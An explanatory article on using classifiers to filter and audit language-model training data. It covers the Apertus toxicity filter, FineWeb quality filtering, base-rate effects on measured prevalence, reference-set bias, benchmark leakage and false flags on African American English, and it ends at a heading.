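# AI classifiers as auditors of AI training data: shared errors, statistical correction and certification

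## How do AI classifiers filter and audit training data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that developers gather mostly from the web. This text runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and includes spam, duplicate pages, private data and abuse. Developers sort it with classifiers, which are programs that give each document a score, such as how likely it is to be toxic. Developers can turn the score into a yes or a no by setting a threshold.

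A classifier works as a filter when its score decides whether a document stays in the training set. It works as an auditor when somebody uses it to report what a dataset contains, such as the share of toxic documents, whether or not anything is removed. The same classifier can do both jobs, but a filtering error removes a harmless document or lets in a harmful one, while an auditing error becomes part of the published figure.

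### The path of a web page into a training set

Apertus is a convenient example because its developers published the data, code and filters. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released this family of language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They trained the models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages.

Suppose the document is a German web page from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes the first steps in processing it. The pipeline removes adult sites using a blocklist of web addresses, then extracts the text from the page's code. A language classifier assigns the page a language and a confidence score. The pipeline keeps the page if the score exceeds a threshold set for that language, which is one standard deviation below the median score but never under 0.3 or over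 0.9. An algorithm called MinHash then groups near-identical pages, and the pipeline keeps one from each group. The remaining pages must satisfy fixed rules. For example, a page must contain at least two very common words of its language and must not repeat itself too much. The resulting dataset has about five billion documents, none of them in English, which the earlier FineWeb dataset covers.

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Apertus team prepared its web data. The team checked the crawling permissions of the largest sites as of January 2025 and dropped every page whose site had opted out of AI crawling, including copies archived years before. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank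 account numbers with markers, and used a classifier to score pages for toxicity. For German and 19 other languages with plenty of web text, a quality classifier also ranked the pages, and the team used only the best 33% for training, or the best 10% late in training.

Other pipelines order the steps differently. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual order as quality filtering, deduplication, then toxicity filtering. Penedo and colleagues moved deduplication earlier so that each filtering experiment would show how the finished dataset performs.

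### The Apertus toxicity filter

The toxicity filter covers nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, first turns the document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A small two-layer neural network, trained separately for each language, then turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1. Fan's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifiers used in Apertus Pretraining* gives two examples: a sentence that ends in "I am happy today" scores 0.001, and one that mentions "violent content" scores 0.97. The paper's sample code cuts each text off at 512 tokens, so the later parts of a long page would not affect its score.

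In each language, the team removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores. They fixed this share beforehand, regardless of how much of the text was toxic, so it can't be used to estimate that amount. If one document in a thousand were toxic, at least 98% of the removed documents would be harmless. If one in ten were toxic, at least half of the toxic documents would remain.

A fixed score threshold removes the need for a quota, but the choice of threshold is still arbitrary. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), a report on an English corpus of three trillion tokens, tested two thresholds for its toxicity classifiers. The filters removed 5.5–7.3% of the content at 0.4 and 29.1–34.9% at 0.0004. Models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better, but the team chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left them short of text. *CuratorKIT* (2026) offers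 a third design, with two thresholds, for the smaller datasets used after the main training. By default it accepts texts that score below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5, and it can send the ones in between to a large language model for further assessment.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not apply the Apertus filter to code, to mathematics or to two collections of educational web pages, which they regarded as filtered already. One of these collections, FineWeb-Edu, supplied the English web text for the first stage of training, so the English toxicity classifier was not used in that stage. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied the filter again to the text for the next generation of models.

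The classifiers learned what counts as toxic from training labels that were mostly written by a language model. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, had people annotate 15 passages from old books and newspapers. They used these annotations to refine their instructions to Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, which then labeled two million passages. Llama scored each passage from 0 to 3 on each of five kinds of harm: violence, and bias by race or origin, by gender or sexuality, by religion and by ability. The Apertus team needed more toxic examples than the data offered, so it counted any passage with a total above 0 as toxic. Arnett and colleagues put most passages with a total of up to 3 in their "no toxicity" class. The two projects can therefore label the same passage differently even if neither project's classifier makes an error.

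The Apertus classifiers are also applied to web pages, although they were developed on old print. Arnett and colleagues tried the reverse, running a classifier built for modern web text on their historical passages, and found that it did badly. It gave high scores to passages with many capital letters, or with words such as "fear" and "army".

### Why people cannot read the corpus

A person who spent one minute on each document and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 8,000 years to review a billion documents. FineWeb2 has five billion. Soldaini and colleagues list among Dolma's limitations that it is impossible to inspect fully. Arnett and colleagues could not afford to have people check even the labels of their two million passages, and they add that such text is taxing to read.

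Large language models are also too slow. On one high-end graphics processor, Llama took 3.43 hours to label 100,000 passages. Celadon, a small classifier that Arnett and colleagues trained on Llama's labels, took five minutes. At those speeds, a billion passages would take Llama almost four years and Celadon 35 days. This is why small classifiers do most of the labeling. Celadon later filtered a large collection of public-domain text, as *Common Corpus* (2025) describes.

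An audit that looks only for words doesn't need a classifier. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, built a search index over 8.6 trillion of the Apertus training tokens and looked up lists of slurs, obscenities and dangerous chemicals. About 1.25 billion English documents contained at least one term from the list of slurs and other abusive language. But the most frequent terms were general ones such as "sex", and the chemical hits were mostly for substances like glycerine and nitric acid. This kind of search counts every match but doesn't distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. Arnett and colleagues had the same problem with a collection of historical newspapers in which "bitch" always meant a female animal.

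The toxic share an auditor measures can also depend on whether they count each text once or count every copy the model will see. The high-quality part of FineWeb2 deliberately includes up to eight copies of a document, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues found that about 68% of the documents in its European portion were duplicates.

### Error rates in an invented corpus

An invented example shows how a classifier's errors add up. A corpus has 1 billion documents, each counted once, and everyone agrees on which are toxic. One million are, so the true share of toxic documents (the prevalence) is 0.1%. The classifier flags 90% of the toxic documents (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

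| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,890,000 |
| Not flagged | 100,000 | 989,010,000 | 989,110,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are toxic: 900,000 out of 10.89 million, or 8.3%. Harmless documents outnumber toxic ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces about 11 times as many false flags as correct ones. This classifier may still be quite acceptable as a filter, because it removes only about 1% of the harmless text and cuts the number of toxic documents from a million to 100,000.

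As an auditor it is badly off. The flagged share follows from an identity:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

With the numbers above, that is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01089, or 1.089%. Anyone who reported this as the toxic share would overstate it almost elevenfold. The same identity has a more revealing form:

flagged share = false positive rate + prevalence × J

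Here J is Youden's J, recall minus false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags toxic and harmless documents equally often. In the example it is 0.89. The classifier would still flag 1% of a corpus with no toxic documents. If the toxic share doubled to 0.2%, the flagged share would rise only from 1.089% to 1.178%.

Published accuracies hide this when they come from balanced test sets, in which half of the documents are toxic. On such a set the invented classifier would have a precision of 98.9%. Fan reports balanced accuracies of 80.13% for English and 94.63% for Portuguese, measured on held-out examples from the same model-labeled source. On a balanced set J equals 2 × accuracy − 1, which gives 0.60 for English and 0.89 for Portuguese, the value in the example. How the English errors divide between missed toxic texts and false alarms does not follow from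 the accuracy. If they divided evenly, the classifier would flag about 199 million documents of the invented corpus, and 0.4% of those flags would be right. (The 5% quota amounts to a stricter threshold, with fewer false alarms and more misses.)

The effect appears in real data for language identification. Penedo and colleagues point out that when a rare language has a common relative, a classifier's precision for the rare language is far lower on the web than on a balanced test. Pages in the common language sometimes made up more than 90% of the supposed rare-language corpus.

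Test sets with realistic proportions are misleading in another way. Celadon was 98.5% accurate on bias by ability, but almost 98% of its training passages scored 0 in that category, so a program that always answered 0 would have done nearly as well. Arnett and colleagues call such figures misleading for this reason. They also report a weighted accuracy of about 70%, which accounts for how the scores are distributed.

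### Sampling error and systematic error

An auditor can score a random sample instead of the whole corpus, but the flagged share will vary from sample to sample. The typical size of this sampling error, called the standard error, is √(q(1 − q)/n), where n is the number of documents in the sample and q is the share the classifier would flag in the whole corpus. Scoring a hundred times as many documents makes the standard error ten times smaller.

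Systematic error is the gap between the estimate and the true value that remains however large the sample is. In the invented corpus, it is 1.089% minus 0.1%, or 0.989 percentage points.

| Documents scored | Expected flagged share | Sampling margin (95%) | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.089% | ±0.203 points | 0.989 points |
| 1 million | 1.089% | ±0.020 points | 0.989 points |
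| 100 million | 1.089% | ±0.002 points | 0.989 points |
| 1 billion (all) | 1.089% | none | 0.989 points |

Scoring more documents reduces sampling error but not systematic error. The audit of a million documents has a sampling margin one-tenth as wide as the audit of ten thousand, but its interval, about 1.07% to 1.11%, is still far from the true rate of 0.1%. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues argue that guarantees about a model's safety require coverage of the full training set. Full coverage removes sampling error, but the audit would still count documents that contain "sex" rather than harmful documents.

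Arnett and colleagues found systematic error in their own totals. Violence was the most common harm in all their collections according to Llama's labels, but they noticed that Llama and the other models they tried reacted strongly to any description of a violent event. Llama may therefore have overcounted violence. Such errors can also differ between groups of writers or topics, which distorts comparisons within a corpus as well as its total.

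The number of documents a classifier flags exceeds the true count by the number of false alarms minus the number of misses, here 9,990,000 − 100,000 = 9,890,000. Three other classifiers could each make exactly a million mistakes on the same corpus, and so have the same accuracy of 99.9%, but give different totals. The first flags nothing, so it misses all one million toxic documents and gives a total of zero. The second finds every toxic document but adds a million false alarms, giving a total of two million. The third misses 500,000 toxic documents and wrongly flags 500,000 others, so its total of one million is correct even though half of its flags are wrong. In a corpus with a tenth of the toxic share, the third classifier's recall and false positive rate would give a total more than five times too high. To find out how the mistakes balance in a given corpus, someone has to compare the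 classifier's scores with labels that people have given to a sample of its documents.

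## What do quality classifiers select?

Quality is harder to define than toxicity, so developers usually choose some text they trust and look for web pages like it. Others ask a large language model to grade pages. Either method can remove far more text than the 5% that the Apertus toxicity filter removed. FineWeb-Edu, the educational collection that Apertus used, leaves out about 92% of its source data, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another model that used it.

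### Ranking pages against a reference set

Classifier-based quality filtering needs two sets of documents. One is a small reference set that the developers take as good, such as Wikipedia articles or a chatbot's answers. The other is a random sample of the crawl, which they take as poor even though it contains good pages too. The procedure has four steps:

1. Every document gets an embedding, as in the Apertus toxicity filter.
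2. The developers train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell the two sets apart. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1.
3. They score part of the crawl to find the threshold that only the top k percent of pages exceed.
4. They score the rest and keep the pages above the threshold.

The reference set is usually too small to train a language model on. Like the toxicity quota, a cut at a fixed percentage can't show how much of the crawl is good.

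What the score measures follows from a short derivation. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the reference set, and p_crawl(x) the probability of drawing it from the crawl. If the classifier sees equal numbers from both, the best possible score is the probability that x came from the reference set:

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

Dividing the top and bottom by p_crawl(x) gives

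s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_crawl(x)

The quantity r is a likelihood ratio. The score increases with r, so ranking pages by either gives the same order. A score of 0.9 means that such a page is nine times as likely in the reference set as in the crawl, not that it has a 90% chance of being good.

A page can therefore score well because it is typical of the reference set or because it is rare in the crawl. Suppose that the invented corpus of 1 billion documents contains three kinds of page:

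| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of crawl | Likelihood ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with worked answers | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 0.95 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 30% | 15% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Everything else | 60% | 84.5% | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Worked answers rank first because the crawl has so few of them, even though articles are three times as common in the reference set. A filter that kept the top 0.5% would keep 5 million pages, all of them worked answers, and nothing that resembles the other 90% of the reference set.

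### Better test scores, worse prediction of the reference set

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, found this effect in trained models. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a crawl of 32 trillion tokens, with five reference sets, including OpenOrca (3 million instructions with chatbot answers), KnowledgePile (a million documents rich in facts), a collection of mathematical pages, and the questions of ARC-Easy, a school science test. For each reference set and several values of k, they trained language models with 350 million parameters, small by current standards. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training.

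Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as selection became stricter, but with the mathematical reference set it dropped again at the strictest setting. Each model's loss on the reference set, which measures how badly the model predicts that text, fell at first and then rose for every reference set except ARC-Easy. If filtering made the training data more like the reference set, this loss should have kept falling. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

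For a model that reproduces its training data perfectly, the loss splits into two parts:

loss on reference set = entropy of reference set + KL divergence from reference set to filtered data

The entropy doesn't depend on k, so a rising loss means that the KL divergence, which measures how far the filtered data are from the reference set, has grown. A 350-million-parameter model is far from perfect, but a further experiment supports this interpretation. The team divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top-scoring part and rose sharply on the bottom-scoring part. The filter had in effect discarded the part of the reference set that looked like ordinary web text.

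Nait Saada and colleagues regard this as useful, because the remaining text is closer to the benchmarks. They used OpenOrca to select the best 20% of the crawl, and a model trained on that text reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used this 20% as a new reference set to filter the crawl again, and a model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtering can beat training on the high-quality set itself, even when that set is large enough. But their large "high-quality" set was a fifth of a web crawl, so the experiment compares looser with stricter filtering and gives little evidence about text that people have selected by hand.

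The classifier can also pick up properties unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca examples did not fix this. The bias disappeared only when the team also used short documents from the crawl as the poor examples. With other reference sets, a classifier can favor longer texts. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt OpenAI's GPT-3 filter, which used Wikipedia, books and popular online articles as its reference set. In a sample of opinion pieces from school newspapers, doubling an article's length raised its score by about 9 percentage points.

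Nait Saada and colleagues propose a test of quality that doesn't depend on the reference set. Clean data should train a model to predict even dirty data better than the dirty data would. This mostly held for text whose words the team had shuffled to varying degrees, but not for pages ranked by the OpenOrca classifier. Models trained on pages from the middle of that ranking predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% itself, perhaps because the middle is more varied.

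### Grades from a language model

FineWeb-Edu uses instructions instead of a reference set. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the developers had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions emphasized primary- and middle-school knowledge because the model might otherwise have favored highly technical pages. The developers then trained a small regression model to predict the grade from a page's embedding, using 410,000 of the graded pages. They ran it over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and kept the pages whose predicted grade rounded to at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

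On the held-out pages, the small model had an F1 score of 82% at this threshold. F1 combines precision and recall, which here measure agreement with Llama because the developers treated its grades as the truth. A classifier that reproduced all of Llama's grades, including the wrong ones, would score 100%, and correcting a mistake would lower its score.

In *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) give enough detail to work out how the errors build up. They had a later Llama model label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality, and trained a classifier on the labels. In a test on 10,000 documents, the classifier rated 2,630 as high, including 700 that Llama had rated lower, mostly medium. Measured against Llama's labels, the classifier's recall for "high" is 77% and its false positive rate is 9%, so Youden's J is 0.68.

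To get J measured against careful human readers, one also needs Llama's own J. If the classifier's result depends on the truth only through Llama's label, then

recall = F + (Llama's recall) × J
false positive rate = F + (Llama's false positive rate) × J

where F and J are the classifier's false positive rate and Youden's J against Llama. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves a simple product: the overall J is Llama's J times the classifier's. If Llama's J were 0.75, the overall value would be 0.75 × 0.68, or 0.51.

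The product may overstate the effect of random mistakes, because a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of grades partly averages them out. Averaging does not remove consistent mistakes, though. If Llama always overrates pages that look like textbooks, the small classifier learns to do the same, and an auditor trained on Llama's grades would probably share the error.

### Topics, places and dialects

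In an early study of what such filters leave out, Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Among the opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The filter was more likely to rate newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas as high quality. Its scores also did not match other measures of quality, such as literary prizes or the factual reliability of news sites. The school newspapers were not a random sample, since all the schools used the same website template.

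In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They found that some quality classifiers act mainly as topic filters. Rule-based filters also had uneven effects. One widely used set of rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law, and 42% of jewelry designers' pages but 16% of counselors'. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26% in Northern Europe to 31% in Eastern Asia. Language filters also removed some English pages from countries where English is not the main language.

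Newer filters also select some kinds of text over others. FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, law, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts Wikipedia and academic papers better than one trained on FineWeb, but it is worse at predicting Reddit posts and a collection of African American tweets.

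*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. Its dialect classifier detected the variety in 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-V2, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Thirteen of the 16 automated filters it tested, including ones for toxicity and language, were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in the mainstream English of white Americans.

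These percentages are flagged shares, so they have the same weakness as the flagged share of toxic documents. The dialect classifier was trained on tweets. Native speakers checked pages it had flagged in another web corpus and found features of the dialect in only 45% of those it had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the false flags were lists of search terms and rappers' names. An educational filter would remove such lists too, so part of the thirtyfold drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu may be a drop in false flags. The comparison of the 16 filters used the same classifier to choose its texts. It is still good evidence that the filters treat the two groups of pages differently, but weaker evidence that dialect is the reason.

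*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) notes that many languages have too little trusted text to train a quality classifier. The team tried using text from other languages instead. A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages almost as the French classifier did, and the model trained on its selection had slightly higher average accuracy. Good writing may have common features across languages, but the team cannot rule out that the classifiers recognize formatting that the reference texts share. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), which mostly reviews earlier studies, still lists minority dialects and low-resource languages among the text that filtering removes.

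*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested several quality filters and found that most of the toxic content remained afterward. This finding is relevant to the Apertus team's decision to skip the toxicity filter for FineWeb-Edu because that dataset had already been filtered. The study didn't test FineWeb-Edu's own filter, but a high grade for educational value doesn't establish that a page is harmless.

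### Can benchmarks vouch for the filter?

Quality filters improve benchmark results, which is the usual defense of them. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, a model with 1.71 billion parameters scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, when trained on FineWeb-Edu and 33% when trained on FineWeb. On ARC, the scores were 57% and 46%. These gains are a sound reason to use the filter if a developer wants a model that answers exam questions.

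A higher test score is weaker evidence that the filter finds good text in general. If the reference set consists of exam questions, the filter selects pages that resemble exams, and the model's exam scores rise whether or not the pages are better in any other way. In the extreme case, Nait Saada and colleagues found that the ARC-Easy questions gave better results on ARC-Easy than any of their other reference sets. No reference set was best on every test.

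Current filters come close to this. The classifiers behind FineWeb2-HQ, the high-quality part of FineWeb2, use a multilingual version of MMLU and a collection of exam questions called Include as reference texts. Turki and colleagues evaluate their filters partly on MMLU and Include. In Spanish, the standard filter raised the Include score from 34.9% to 37.3% but lowered the score on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 46.2% to 45.4%. In Chinese, however, the XNLI score rose by five points, so resemblance to the reference texts can't be the whole explanation. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes an even more circular method, in which developers choose the classifier's good examples by testing whether they improve a language model's performance.

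Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how much of the gain from FineWeb-Edu's filter comes from topic and format alone. They sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then drew pages at random in the same proportions of topics and formats that the filter produces. Billion-parameter models trained on these pages achieved 84% of the filter's average gain across nine benchmarks. Most of the filter's advantage in this test therefore came from selecting more science and fewer entertainment pages, rather than from finding the better pages on each subject.

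The same experiment gave a different result for DCLM, another large English dataset. Its filter uses chatbot conversations and popular Reddit explanations as the reference set. Topics and formats accounted for only 35% of the filter's gain, and the filter improved scores on eight of the nine benchmarks. This is the best evidence that a quality filter can do more than select favored subjects, although the benchmarks are mostly short questions with short answers.

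On HellaSwag, by contrast, where a model must pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, FineWeb-Edu did worse than the unfiltered baseline (56.0% against 57.5%). *SmolLM2* (2025) similarly reports that FineWeb-Edu was better on MMLU and ARC, and DCLM on HellaSwag. Wettig and colleagues also found that both filters made their models worse at predicting held-out web text. Whether a filter improves the data therefore depends on which of these tests matter to the developer.

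Web crawls sometimes contain benchmark questions. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions with their solutions among 99,965 web pages and ranked all the documents with four quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier put every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. A filter that keeps the top 5% would make such leaked questions about 20 times as common. In the invented corpus, 1,000 leaked pages are one document in a million; after filtering they would be one in 50,000. Godey and colleagues' own classifier, which scores text for accuracy and clarity, did not noticeably favor the questions.

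It is less clear how much leakage contributes to published gains. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched training samples for items from 12 benchmarks and found overlaps for under 0.3% of items in nine of them. The other three, including MMLU, overlapped most with FineWeb-Edu, but the matches were background passages rather than answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that leakage has recently worsened and now affects models that have had only their initial training. It distinguishes training on leaked test questions from training on similar material. Deleting exact matches removes leaked questions, but a filter that selects exam-like pages will still raise exam scores.

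Godey and colleagues' models, trained on text chosen for linguistic quality, scored below most models of similar size on benchmarks, but a language model acting as judge preferred the passages they generated, in both French and English. The judge has biases of its own, however. The filter may not have caused the low benchmark scores, since the team names several other possible reasons. In a smaller trial, training on the top 10% of pages ranked by its classifier gave about the same results on five benchmarks as training on FineWeb-Edu.

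Benchmarks are least informative about the text that filters remove. Deas and colleagues point out that common benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a filter could delete all of it without lowering benchmark scores. To find that loss, people must read a random sample of the discarded pages.

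## Which text do toxicity and bias classifiers get wrong?

Toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text that resembles abuse and miss hostile text that is worded politely. Names of minority groups, swearing, slurs that a group uses about itself, and African American English (which Deas and colleagues call African American Language) can cause false alarms. An audit that compares groups may then report a difference that doesn't exist.

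### How harmless words come to count as toxic

Soldaini and colleagues trained Dolma's two toxicity classifiers, one for hate and one for obscenity, on Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a set of forum comments with tags such as "toxic", "threat", "insult" and "obscene". A comment tagged only as obscene was a harmless example for the hate classifier and an example of obscenity for the other. The obscenity classifier could therefore flag friendly swearing that the hate classifier let through.

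Some labels are wrong in a consistent direction. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) explains that paid annotators often don't know African American English and mistake it for abuse. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), annotators called fewer tweets in African American English offensive when they were told a tweet's likely dialect. A classifier trained on the uncorrected labels learns to treat the dialect's spelling and grammar as signs of toxicity.

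A classifier can make mistakes even if every label in its training set is correct, because much abuse is aimed at minorities and mentions them by name. Suppose a training set has 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 are toxic, and "Muslim" appears in 300 of the toxic comments and 450 of the harmless ones. Then 40% of the comments containing the word are toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. A classifier that used only this word would give these comments a score of 0.4, which correctly reflects the share that are toxic.

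The score is much too high for the invented web corpus, where one document in a thousand is toxic. If the word appears in 3% of toxic documents and 0.5% of harmless ones, the same rates as in the comments, then it appears in 30,000 toxic documents and almost 5 million harmless ones. Only 0.6% of the documents with the word are toxic, but the classifier still gives them a score of 0.4. Real classifiers combine many features, so other words can outweigh this word, but it still pushes the score up.

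A classifier flags text that scores above a threshold, which the developer picks. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier also trained on Jigsaw comments. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and the same sentence about a "Muslim guy" scored 0.90. A threshold of 0.7 flags only the second sentence, while 0.5 flags both and 0.95 flags neither. The difference in how often a classifier flags text about two groups therefore depends partly on the threshold.

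### A false difference between two groups

Suppose 1% of the documents written by each of two groups, A and B, are toxic. A classifier finds 80% of the toxic documents from each group, but it also wrongly flags 2% of group A's harmless documents and 6% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True toxic share | 1% | 1% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| Flagged share | 2.8% | 6.7% |
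| Precision | 29% | 12% |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 89% | 87% |

The flagged shares are 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.78% for group A and 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.06 = 6.74% for group B. Group B appears 2.4 times as toxic as group A, entirely because of false alarms. Correcting both shares with group A's error rates would widen the apparent gap. Group A's estimate would be the true 1%, but group B's would be (6.74% − 2%) / 0.78, or 6.1%, although its true share is also 1%. A correction needs error rates measured separately for each group.

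Overall accuracy hides the problem because it weights each group by its size. If group B wrote 5% of the documents, the classifier's accuracy on the whole collection would be 97.6%, compared with 97.8% if group B had the same false positive rate as group A. Tripling one group's false positive rate therefore lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A test set with equal amounts of toxic and non-toxic text doesn't help much either, because the classifier does equally well on both groups' toxic text.

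Small samples can also produce false differences between groups. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten groups for which a classifier had the same 10% error rate. With 100 test cases per group, the best and worst groups differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 cases per group, the average gap was still 4.6 points, so a group can rank last by chance.

### What filtering did to language models in 2021

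Two studies from 2021 examined how such errors reach a language model. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues filtered C4, a cleaned web crawl, with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier from Jigsaw. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on all of C4, and others on only the documents that scored below each of three thresholds. They had each model continue each prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

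| Threshold | Documents kept | Harmless prompts with a continuation flagged as toxic | Loss on low-scoring text | Loss on high-scoring text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering reduced toxicity, and human raters agreed. It also made the models worse at predicting text, especially text that Perspective scored as toxic, some of which was harmless. On tweets, the loss rose more for African American English than for the English typical of white Americans, although the unfiltered model was already worse at African American English (5.53 against 4.77). On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model predicted text about women and men equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women.

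Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 continuations for each method they tried, including ways of steering or filtering a model's output. After the strongest interventions, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. As in the invented corpus, false alarms outnumber correct flags when toxicity is rare. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

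The classifier and the human raters also disagreed about dialect. When the prompts were tweets in African American English, the unfiltered model produced at least one flagged continuation for 72% of them, against 59% for tweets in white-aligned English. After the strictest filtering, the figures were 22% and 14%. People who rated 100 continuations in each setting found almost no difference between the dialects. Their average toxicity ratings were 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering, and 0.02 and 0.04 after. The standard errors were between 0.02 and 0.04, so the ratings could have missed a difference of several hundredths, but much of the gap in the automatic scores may come from how Perspective scores the dialects rather than from the text's toxicity.

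Xu and colleagues tried to detoxify GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after its initial training. They used four methods, including further training on harmless comments and steering the output with a classifier. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method doubled the model's perplexity on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. Under the strongest setting of another method, that ratio rose to almost 400.

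Crowdworkers also compared the continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. They found that the detoxified models changed the subject more often when the prompt was in African American English. This is useful evidence because it doesn't rely on perplexity, which can miss a loss of coverage. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit that shows why. Suppose a filter on a model's output lets through every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then gives each text at least ε times its original probability, so

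increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

where n is the number of tokens. A filter that let through only 1% of texts about actresses could make such texts a hundred times rarer, but it would raise the loss on a 500-token text by at most 0.009 per token. A large increase in loss is therefore evidence of harm to a group, while a small one doesn't rule it out.

These models are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is today. But developers still filter data with small classifiers, and the ones used for Dolma were trained on the same kind of comments.

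### Dolma's check by location

Soldaini and colleagues tested their toxicity classifier for dialect bias. They took unfiltered comments from Reddit forums that were devoted to particular countries and had more than 50,000 comments, then compared the share the classifier flagged for each country. At every threshold, the shares for any two countries differed by less than 5%. They concluded that there was little or no bias.

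The test is too coarse to support that conclusion for African American English. It uses location to stand in for dialect, which the team itself calls a "crude proxy", and a forum about the United States mixes speakers of African American English with everyone else. The team also had to assume that the forums were equally toxic. If they weren't, a difference in actual toxicity could have hidden a difference in false alarms. The 5% margin is also wide. If it means percentage points, the two invented groups above would pass, because their flagged shares differ by only 4 points.

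### Are current classifiers better?

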